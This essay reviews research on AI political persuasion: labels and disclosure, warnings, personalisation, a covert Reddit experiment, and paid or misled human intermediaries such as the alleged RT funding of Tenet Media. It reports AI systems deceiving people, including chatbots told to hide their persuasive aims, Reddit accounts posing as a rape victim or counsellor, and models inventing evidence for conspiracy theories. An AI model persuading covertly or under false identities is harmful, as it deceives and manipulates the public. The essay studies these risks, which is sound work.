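Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 2 points in either direction. Messages labeled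 as human-written raised support by about 1 point more than those labeled as AI-written, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they had not simply ignored it.

The experiment took place in 2024 and used little-discussed policies on which people had weak opinions. The word "expert" may also have made the AI seem more credible. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a plainer label in live conversations between 1,500 UK adults and a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Agreement rose by 12.6 points on a 0–100 scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. However, the label gave participants little new information, because 98% to 99% of them in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI.

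Some studies have found that a message's stated source affects how people judge it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities, or judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. These experiments mostly measured how people rated the messages, not whether they changed their minds. Evidence on beliefs is mixed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, cites an experiment with 554 people in which an AI reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought it was human. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers a similar experiment in which it made no difference whether participants thought the AI was human.

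Labels may matter more when the arguments are bad. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), readers rated how logical they found comments that contained fallacies. The average rating was 3.35 for comments labeled as human-written, 2.48 for those labeled as AI-written, and 2.35 for those with no label. So the human label made bad arguments seem more logical, and the AI label did not hurt them compared with no label. This gives an actor with weak arguments a reason to invent a human author, but little reason to hide that an AI wrote them.

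An argument can be sound no matter who wrote it, but a picture of an event is evidence only if a camera took it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another.

### Why people may listen more to an AI

Labelling a message as AI-written can even make people more receptive to it. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which participants read a message arguing against their own position on a policy. Those who thought an AI had written it were more open to it, more willing to share it and less hostile towards the other side. The researchers suggest this is because people see AI as well informed, unbiased and not intending to persuade. If so, participants did trust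 the source, but a leading actor could make an AI biased or have it try to persuade people without their noticing. The experiments measured openness to opposing views, though, and people can be open to a view without changing their minds.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) offers another explanation, that people argue back less against an AI. In its experiments, participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Their partner was always a language model told to argue the opposite view, but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their views more.

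In Tomaino's pilot studies, many people described an AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having a fixed one, and saw little point in trying to change its mind. This matters because arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief. The AI's advantage shrank when participants heard that it was open to persuasion, and also when their goal was to persuade it. The AI had no advantage when participants received a message they could not answer.

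Tomaino's result for one-way messages fits the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, in which participants only read a text. Tomaino's other results are harder to reconcile with the chatbot experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which it made no measurable difference whether the chatbot called itself human or AI. Perhaps people defend their views on immigration more readily than their views on exercise, whoever they are talking to. In any case, there is little sign that voters would resist political arguments merely because an AI wrote them.

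### Learning that the AI means to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and an order to hide its goal. The average shift in this group was 6.3 points, about half that in the other groups. The chatbot had no information about which group it was talking to, so it could not adapt its arguments. Participants who saw the card reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought less of the campaign behind it.

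In all three groups, the researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants without the card could therefore have guessed that someone wanted to persuade them, but this seems to have protected them very little. Perhaps they did not think about it, or perhaps the card put people off mainly because it revealed the order to conceal. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because the card disclosed everything at once. A campaign that openly announced its aim, and had no such order to reveal, might lose less of its persuasive effect.

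A much vaguer warning can also reduce AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a conversation that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with an AI, and the warning reduced the change in their views by 1.8 points on a 0–100 scale. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of fifteen political questions, and the warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, a result of borderline statistical significance. Telling some participants which side the AI would argue for produced almost no further reduction.

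Orchinik and Rand combined the two experiments and estimated that warnings cut persuasion by 48.1%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. That figure is an average of the percentage reductions across topics. In points, warnings reduced persuasion by an average of 2.1, compared with an average shift of 8.4 among people who saw no warning, which suggests a cut of about a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently, so "about half" is a rough figure.

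With the warning, participants' trust in AI in general fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. They apparently became more careful in that conversation without becoming suspicious of AI overall. That helps if people want to keep the benefits of AI, but one warning might do little to make them careful in the next conversation.

Warnings have not significantly reduced chatbots' influence in other settings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. Warning banners changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose a book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. Without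 disclosure, 61.2% chose a promoted book. With an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that people choosing a book have no position to defend, so a warning gives them nothing to argue about, which would fit Tomaino's account. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of their disclosure depended on whether participants had already supported the policy, and we might have expected it to help opponents more. Another possibility is that shoppers don't mind sponsorship if they like the book. A warning that works in a political debate may not work as well when someone asks an assistant for help.

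### Learning whom the AI serves

People who know that an AI is trying to persuade them may still not know who gains if it succeeds. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came closest to testing this. In conversations with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT tried to talk each of them out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves.

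Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. All of this was true. Altman had given money to causes on both sides, so the researchers could use this kind of material with both Democrats and Republicans.

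Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. It fell by 0.93 points among people who had read about the training data and by 0.86 among those who had also read about Altman, so the two warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The details about Altman added little, and the difference between the two versions may be due to chance. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, rather than dismissing the AI or giving up on the conversation.

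Nearly three quarters of the effect remained, even though participants had just read that both the tool and the head of the company that made it leaned towards their opponents. But an accusation of bias is a milder warning than evidence that the company stands to gain. OpenAI has no obvious interest in whether an American voter supports rent control, another of the topics, while a company that runs data centres would gain directly if voters rejected a tax on data centres. None of these political experiments told participants that the chatbot was working for a company with money at stake, so they did not test the disclosure that would matter most to a distrusted leading actor.

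### Trust by default

Showing people a chatbot's instructions removed about half of its persuasive effect, even though its arguments stayed the same, so trust played some part in persuasion. Much of the effect in these experiments seems to have depended on people not suspecting a motive. They trusted an unfamiliar speaker somewhat by default, perhaps more readily because researchers had arranged the conversation, and trusted it less when they had a reason to.

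A warning may make people think harder about the arguments without changing how much they trust the speaker. The finding that general trust in AI hardly changed fits this explanation. But people who start checking arguments only after a warning were relying on the speaker before it. Both explanations suggest that a leading actor does not need to earn people's trust as long as it gives them no reason for suspicion.

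Default trust does not fully explain the effect either, because people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved by 6.3 points. They may have thought its facts were true even though it had picked them to suit its case, much as a juror can believe a lawyer's evidence without trusting the lawyer. Premise 2 therefore holds well when the principal is unknown, and partly when people know that someone is trying to persuade them. It could still fail for a principal that people know and dislike. In the Yale experiment, *Pravda* had no net effect on students' views on submarines.

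The disclosure results also make premise 1 depend on premise 4. In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved people by about 12.9 points. If disclosure halved that effect, it would be about 6.5 points, less than the 8.3 points that elite debaters achieved with no disclosure. The comparison is rough because the disclosure experiment used a different model and different policies. Still, it suggests that a leading actor whose purpose became known could lose its advantage over skilled humans whose purpose stayed hidden.

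## Undisclosed messages tailored to the individual

People are harder to persuade once they learn that a message has a hidden purpose, so a leading actor has a reason to leave its name off its messages. It could also tailor its arguments to what it knows about each reader. Either tactic could work without the other, and the evidence for them differs a lot, though warnings about AI propaganda often treat them as one.

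An undisclosed message may hide its AI author, its purpose or the person or group behind it. It need not be personalised; an anonymous leaflet, for example, may go to every house in a town. A charity's letter that thanks a donor for last year's gift is personalised, but the donor knows who is asking and why.

Concealing a message's source avoids the distrust readers might have of that source, while personalisation tries to find the argument that will work best on a particular reader, whoever makes it. The two can conflict, since people may wonder how a stranger came to know so much about them.

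Gahn and Kruschinski (2026), in *Targeting and/or tailoring⁈*, distinguish targeting, which is deciding who sees an advertisement, from tailoring, which is changing its content for different groups. An AI company that sent one leaflet about the data-centre tax only to builders would be targeting without tailoring. Personalisation is tailoring for a single person.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

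Suppose a text message opens with the name of a campaign against the data-centre tax but doesn't say that an AI wrote it. The message counts as undisclosed, but the reader can still see who sent it and what they want, and can distrust the campaign accordingly. Hiding the AI also gains the campaign little, since labelling a message as AI-written barely changes how much it persuades people. A leading actor would gain almost nothing from such a message unless the campaign was a front for that actor, and then the important thing hidden would be the actor's involvement.

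Pen-names are harder to classify. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the US Constitution in newspapers under the name "Publius". Readers knew which side Publius was on, but someone who distrusted Hamilton could not apply that distrust to the essays. By the definition, these were undisclosed messages, even though their purpose was plain. Readers can at least see that an obvious pen-name hides the writer's identity, and they can allow for that. A realistic false identity, such as a nurse with an invented career, removes that warning and adds credentials the writer lacks.

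A chatbot could also say that it is an AI working for a campaign without disclosing the file it holds on the user. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies an extreme version, in which a language model adapts to people's physiological signals without their knowledge. The definition excludes the campaign chatbot because the user knows the author, the purpose and the principal. The user can still discount everything the chatbot says, so hiding the file does not avoid their distrust, though many people would object to it for other reasons.

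### From a profile to a message

Tailoring a message automatically takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can waste the effort. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a system that handles every step. It summarizes a covert experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on the discussion site Reddit.

The system first used a language model to guess a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. According to Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, people's Facebook likes also indicate their personality type, so advertisers may be able to reach a given type without asking anyone's consent.

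A mix of models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1) then used the profile to write 16 candidate replies. Another model chose among them in a knockout tournament, comparing two at a time. The system posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

A conversational system can also adapt to a person's answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes a chatbot that generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. The second model was trained on 56,283 conversations.

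In the data-centre tax example, such a system might read a woman's posts and infer that she has young children and votes for the left. It could then skip the argument about investment and write that the region would have less money for schools. If she answered that a rich company can afford to pay, it could argue that someone other than the company would bear the cost. Tailoring the messages this way helps only if the system's inferences about her are correct and she finds the argument about schools more convincing than the one about investment.

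### How much there is to gain

Tailoring a message to each person helps only if people respond differently to the same arguments. If one argument works best on everyone, tailoring can't improve on sending everyone that argument.

Suppose that half the public would move 10 points after hearing argument A and 6 after hearing argument B, and that the other half would move 6 after A and 10 after B. Sending everyone the same argument moves people 8 points on average. Tailoring the argument to each person moves them 10 points on average if the sender always knows which half they belong to, 9 if it guesses right three times in four, and 8 if it guesses at random. The gain from tailoring is (*p* − ½) × *d*, where *p* is the chance of guessing right and *d* is the difference in effect between the better and the worse argument.

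*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured this gain in a much larger sample than earlier work. In its three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it into the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine personal details, such as age and party. They also gave all this information to the model that selected replies.

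Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points on a 0–100 scale of agreement, from 8.5 points without it. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. In the simple model above, a system that guessed the better argument correctly three times in four would gain 0.43 points if that argument beat the worse one by only about 1.7 points. The researchers also concluded that people differ only a little in what persuades them.

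Other changes to the AI made more difference:

| Change | Points added on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Selecting the reply with the best prediction (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of one message from it | 2.94 |
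| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personalisation had roughly the same effect as one or two extra claims. Selecting replies was less useful for models that companies had already trained extensively, adding 0.63 points on average.

A leading actor's rivals may not need the best AI to compete, because reply selection made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers estimated that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, but that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Opponents could find and publicise these errors.

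### Two smaller experiments

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared generic and tailored messages directly. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans in total, one on immigration and one on politics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view, or for one side or the other if they had none. Some participants read a generic message, some read one written by GPT-4 using their age, religion, income, party and other details, and some had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4.

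The messages moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the attitude scale, and the tailored ones were not clearly more persuasive than the generic ones. Argyle and colleagues found that the tailored messages were worded differently but made largely the same core arguments. Perhaps the strongest arguments on these topics are the same for nearly everyone, or perhaps GPT-4 was poor at finding better ones. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or larger, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43.

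Researchers often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* as evidence for the other side. In that experiment, 900 Americans debated GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher.

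This figure compares GPT-4 with human opponents who had no personal information, so it combines the effect of using an AI with the effect of personalising. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the six facts isolates personalisation. The paper originally reported a significant difference there too, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personalisation raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. Personalisation may still have produced a large gain in the debates, but the results no longer establish that it produced any.

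### Why the studies disagree

After the correction, these three studies conflict much less than they seemed to, since a small gain would fit all of them. Other studies have found clearer benefits. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people, in which ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports the same for political advertisements matched to personality.

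The disagreement may come partly from what researchers count as a generic message. Even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to the reasons a person gives in conversation. The "non-personalised" chatbots were already adapting in this way, so demographic facts may have added little to the information they got from the conversation. A single advertisement can't adapt to a person's replies, so a profile could help more there, although Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain with single messages either.

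Length probably matters too, because an AI that makes 20 or 30 claims in a conversation can use every good argument it has. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, so the choice of argument mattered more. The researchers who ran the debates suspected that any advantage came from the choice of issues, because they found no meaningful change in writing style.

Studies also use the word "personalisation" for different things. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) lists three strategies: signalling to people that a message is meant for them, giving them information about themselves, and matching the content to whatever influences their behaviour. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 not to mention participants' characteristics, which left it mainly with the third strategy. A hidden actor would often face the same restriction, because showing that it knew about the reader could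 expose it.

An actor can also test messages on different groups instead of having an AI guess what will work. Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues did this in a 2023 study. According to MIT News, tailoring advertisements on a single issue to one trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Tailoring to several traits at once brought no further benefit. If an advertisement has a small effect, a 70% increase may add only a point or two.

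A message tailored on a wrong guess about the reader can be less persuasive than one that isn't tailored at all. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two donation studies in which appeals written for the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies.

Tailoring that works in a survey may fail when people are free to scroll past. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms. Personalised versions did not significantly increase engagement, and for some groups certain kinds of tailoring reduced it. Engagement is not a measure of persuasion, but an advertisement cannot persuade people who ignore it. Even without targeting instructions, the wording shifted Meta's delivery towards the intended audience by up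 to 8%.

A leading actor might have far better information than any of these researchers. The maker of a popular assistant could have years of a user's private conversations, and Argyle and colleagues accept that some hard-to-obtain fact about a person might make a difference. Newer models may also use such facts better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that recent models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, a result not seen in earlier research. But that result concerns persuasion in general, and none of these experiments tested personalisation with years of private data.

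On present evidence, hiding a chatbot's instructions helps a leading actor much more than personalising its messages. Showing people the instructions cut the chatbot's effect by more than 6 points on a 0–100 scale, while personalisation added less than half a point. The two figures come from different experiments, but the gap is large. Similarly, *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes an experiment in which people often failed to notice personalised advertisements in a chatbot's replies, and trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them.

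### The covert experiment on Reddit

The Zurich researchers tested messages that were both undisclosed and tailored to the individual, on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider or change their view, the poster awards the commenter a symbol called a delta.

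Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used its author's inferred profile. "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

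| Comments | Share that earned a delta | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| Human | 2.7% | | |

The percentiles compare each AI average with the records of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

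Personalised replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But the generic replies were also tailored to some extent, because each one answered the person's own explanation of what they believed.

The Decoder reports a total of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. This is well below the rates for personalised and generic replies, probably because the total includes follow-up comments and comments on posts that were later deleted. The researchers left deleted posts out of their analysis.

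The AI accounts also invented identities. Linch mentions an AI pretending to be a rape victim, another acting as a trauma counsellor, and another posing as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers wrote that one of them had reviewed every comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical went out, and their summary does not mention the invented identities.

These identities also make the results harder to interpret. A comment from a supposed trauma counsellor still has a source, a false one with apparent expertise, so some of the deltas may reflect trust in invented credentials.

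The researchers reported that no user of the forum raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the forum had not agreed to it. When the experiment became public in April 2025, Reddit condemned it as unethical, and the researchers scrapped the study after the backlash.

### What the Reddit experiment cannot show

People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want to hear the other side, and the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post. Most political messages reach people who have not asked to have their views challenged. A delta also does not show how far a view moved or how long the change lasted. A poster might award one for a single good point and still vote as before.

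The comparison with human users is uneven. Each AI comment was chosen as the best of 16 drafts and could include a made-up life story to suit the argument. Human commenters can lie too, but presumably most don't. The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because of deletions. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's reported success rates are too high.

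Linch compares the result with an OpenAI test in which paid raters judged arguments like those on the forum and placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Linch thinks typical experiments underestimate what AI can do, and that a covert, dishonest experiment is closer to how a malicious actor would behave. The point about realism is fair, but the two tests also differed in who judged the arguments, how the systems selected their replies and whether they invented identities, so we can't tell which difference caused the gap.

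The experiment also did not measure how much the secrecy helped. None of the accounts disclosed that they were AI or that researchers ran them, so the experiment had no accounts with disclosure to compare them with.

The AI also argued against whatever each author believed, so the people it persuaded moved in many different directions. A leading actor would need to move many people in the same direction on one issue, including people who had never asked to have their minds changed.

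## Persuasion passed on by people the audience already trusts

A leading actor can use a human intermediary to reach people who never asked to have their minds changed. The intermediary is someone they already listen to, who passes on the message in their own name. Distrust of the leading actor then matters only if the connection is discovered.

### Why intermediaries speak

Some intermediaries are paid and know who is paying them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), US campaigns pay social media influencers for supportive videos and often hide the payments from viewers.

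Others take money but are wrong about where it comes from. If the AI company in the data-centre example set up a foundation for regional jobs, and the foundation hired a local podcaster, the podcaster could honestly deny working for the company.

Many intermediaries get nothing in return and believe what they say. A union official might ask an AI assistant about the tax, find its slanted answer convincing and repeat it at a meeting. The official is then an intermediary for whoever slanted the answer, as are staff who relay an assistant's slanted advice to their boss. Some people also feel so attached to an AI that they speak up on its behalf.

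Real people can have several motives at once. *Political Relational Influencers*, by Goodwin, Joseff and colleagues, draws on interviews with 18 people involved in influence campaigns and uses one term for creators who promote causes with or without payment. A creator may well take money for saying what they already believe, in which case the payment changes how often the audience hears the opinion without changing the creator's mind.

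### The two-step flow

In the 1940s the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied how American voters decided during a presidential campaign. They proposed that ideas often travel from the media to *opinion leaders*, who follow public affairs more closely than most people, and from them to everyone else. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this idea, the *two-step flow of communication*, in a 1955 book. An opinion leader may just be a colleague whom others ask about politics.

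In Zaller's account of opinion change, people must receive a message and then accept it, and opinion leaders make both more likely. People who would skip a political advertisement still listen to a friend, and they are more willing to accept the message because they trust the friend.

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *How social media creators shape mass politics* that people who make videos for Instagram, TikTok and YouTube now play the role that church leaders and union organisers once did. They cite a survey in which 37% of Americans aged 18 to 29 regularly got news from such creators. Followers often come to feel they know a creator they have never met, which researchers call a *parasocial* relationship. Most creators also have no editor to ask where a claim came from.

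This route works only if the principal wins over the intermediary, the intermediary passes the message on, and the audience responds. The success rates of these steps multiply. If a principal wins over a fifth of the people it approaches and a tenth of those speak up, only 2% of the people it approached pass the message on.

### Winning over the intermediary

AI can change the minds of ordinary people who might repeat what they hear, even when it argues for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes, and the participant rated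 their confidence again. In three of the studies, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

| AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
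| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The models raised belief in the theory about as readily as they lowered it, except for the version restricted to accurate claims and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Such refusals make a model harder for outsiders to misuse, but they would not stop the company that trained it, which can change how it behaves.

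The restriction to accurate claims worked partly because GPT-4o sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, apparently by choosing true claims that suggested a false conclusion. A careful intermediary might therefore check every claim, find nothing wrong and still pass on a misleading argument.

A convinced intermediary may also change their mind. In the first study, participants who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a second AI that corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before they heard the case.

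Costello and colleagues excluded anyone with a firm view on the theory they had chosen. An opinion leader on data-centre taxes probably has a firm view and knows the counterarguments, so that person may be harder for an AI to persuade than the participants were. A more promising target might be someone people trust for other reasons, such as a comedian or football coach, who has never thought much about the tax.

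A principal with money can pay trusted people to pass on its message instead of persuading them. *The Influencer Economy Is Political Infrastructure*, by emilyinyourphone, describes Maria Comstock, a TikTok creator who interviews former spies. Before the 2024 US election, groups on the left offered her $2,000 for a sponsored video, and groups on the right offered $36,000 for the same thing. She worked with the left because of her values, but suspected that many creators would have taken the higher offer. A rich AI company could easily pay such sums, but some of the people whose support would be most valuable would refuse, particularly if they disliked the company.

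### Commentators misled about the payer

People who would refuse money from a distrusted principal might accept it from someone else. US prosecutors allege that the Russian state broadcaster RT, a deeply distrusted principal, exploited this. After sanctions and the loss of its distributors forced RT to end formal operations in the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Union, its editor-in-chief spoke of building an "entire empire of covert projects" to influence Western audiences.

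According to the US Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva put nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that made online videos. The indictment alleges that they moved the money through foreign shell companies and used fake personas. It does not name the company, but Courthouse News matched the description to Tenet Media, whose commentators included Tim Pool and Dave Rubin.

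The State Department said RT had paid "unwitting Americans" to carry the Kremlin's message, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US accuses Russian propaganda outlet RT of interference in 2024 election* (2024). In The Daily Muck's *Alleged RT Agents Charged With Deceiving American Public*, Tayler Hansen, another Tenet commentator, denies the allegations and says they shocked him.

The charges are conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people doing political work for foreign principals to register. Byline Times (2024) reported that both defendants were at large when prosecutors unsealed the indictment in September 2024. No later developments are known, including any trial or verdict, so the account remains an allegation.

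Alliance for Securing Democracy's *US authorities indict two RT employees for covertly funding Russian propaganda* reports that the scheme's videos about immigration, inflation, foreign policy and other subjects got more than 16 million views on YouTube alone. If the account is right, that works out at about 60 cents per YouTube view, although the company also posted on TikTok, Instagram and X. Nobody knows how many viewers changed their minds. The commentators already had opinions and followers, so some of the money may have paid for things they would have said anyway.

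The scheme did not depend on AI. An AI could run the fake personas more cheaply and write to far more commentators, but someone would still have to send the money, and payments leave records. Tenet had been running for less than a year when it shut down after the indictment.

### Passing the message on

People can be convinced of something and still keep quiet about it. In the last of their four studies, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 participants to write a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before the conversation and another after it. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share each post publicly, and the researchers counted a rating above 50 as willingness to share. The researchers did not publish the posts.

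After the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for a theory had much less effect. The share willing to post in support rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and any of these increases could be due to chance. After conversations with GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points. Even when the AI argued the side it was supposed to, arguing against a theory shifted posts about three times as much as arguing for one.

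Claude and Grok therefore raised belief by more than 20 points but produced few new advocates. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than what they believe, since spreading falsehoods can damage their reputations. If so, the intermediaries a principal most wants are even less likely to become advocates, because they are valued for their reputations and have more to lose.

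But the gap between belief and posting could be much smaller in ordinary politics. Conspiracy theories are unusually embarrassing to post about, and a fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false. Saying that a tax will reduce employment is respectable even if it turns out to be wrong. The study does not show whether people held back from posting because the theories were false or because they sounded disreputable.

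The models were good at talking people out of sharing posts they had been willing to pass on. This suggests that a leading actor with sound arguments against a rival's claim might gain more by discouraging people from spreading it than by recruiting its own messengers.

Paying an intermediary makes them more likely to pass on the message, but they may lose part of their audience by doing so. Chmel and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Kim and York of people who had commented often on certain Instagram influencers over a long period. These followers disengaged when the influencers suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began.

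### Whether the audience moves

The best evidence on audiences comes from a field experiment that Chmel and colleagues ran during the 2024 US election campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged many of them to follow five new creators from August to December. Some participants got left-leaning creators who talked mostly about politics. Others got creators who mostly made videos about topics such as food, fashion or humour but sometimes covered political issues. A comparison group got creators who avoided politics, and another group got no recommendations.

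The mostly apolitical creators were paid intermediaries who knew who was paying them. An organisation, the Better Internet Initiative, paid each of them to make about ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos on climate, health, democracy or the economy. The creators chose the issues and presented them in their own voice. Two of the paper's authors helped run this programme but had no access to the study's data.

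The researchers expected that many people would not watch without an incentive, so they randomly varied the encouragement from the start. Some participants got only the recommendations, which had a modest effect on how much they watched. Others could also earn $1 for each creator they followed, and a third group could earn $20 every two weeks by correctly answering questions about their creators' videos. This third group reported watching about 11 to 15 videos per creator over the four months, and the results below are for them.

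Shortly before the election, people following either kind of left-leaning creator held policy views 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations more liberal than people following non-political creators. That is about 3 or 4 points on a 0–100 scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Much of this gap arose because the non-political creators' followers had become more conservative, perhaps from spending more time on social media. Compared with people who got no recommendations, the left-leaning creators' followers were at most about 0.05 standard deviations more liberal, which is indistinguishable from zero. By January, the policy views of the left-leaning creators' followers no longer differed from those of either comparison group.

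The effects on donations and reported votes were clearer. When participants chose causes to donate to in January, following left-leaning creators increased giving to liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points compared with either group. People who followed the mostly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. But Chmel and colleagues found no effect on turnout, protests or other political participation, so the creators changed some opinions without turning their followers into activists who might have spread the message.

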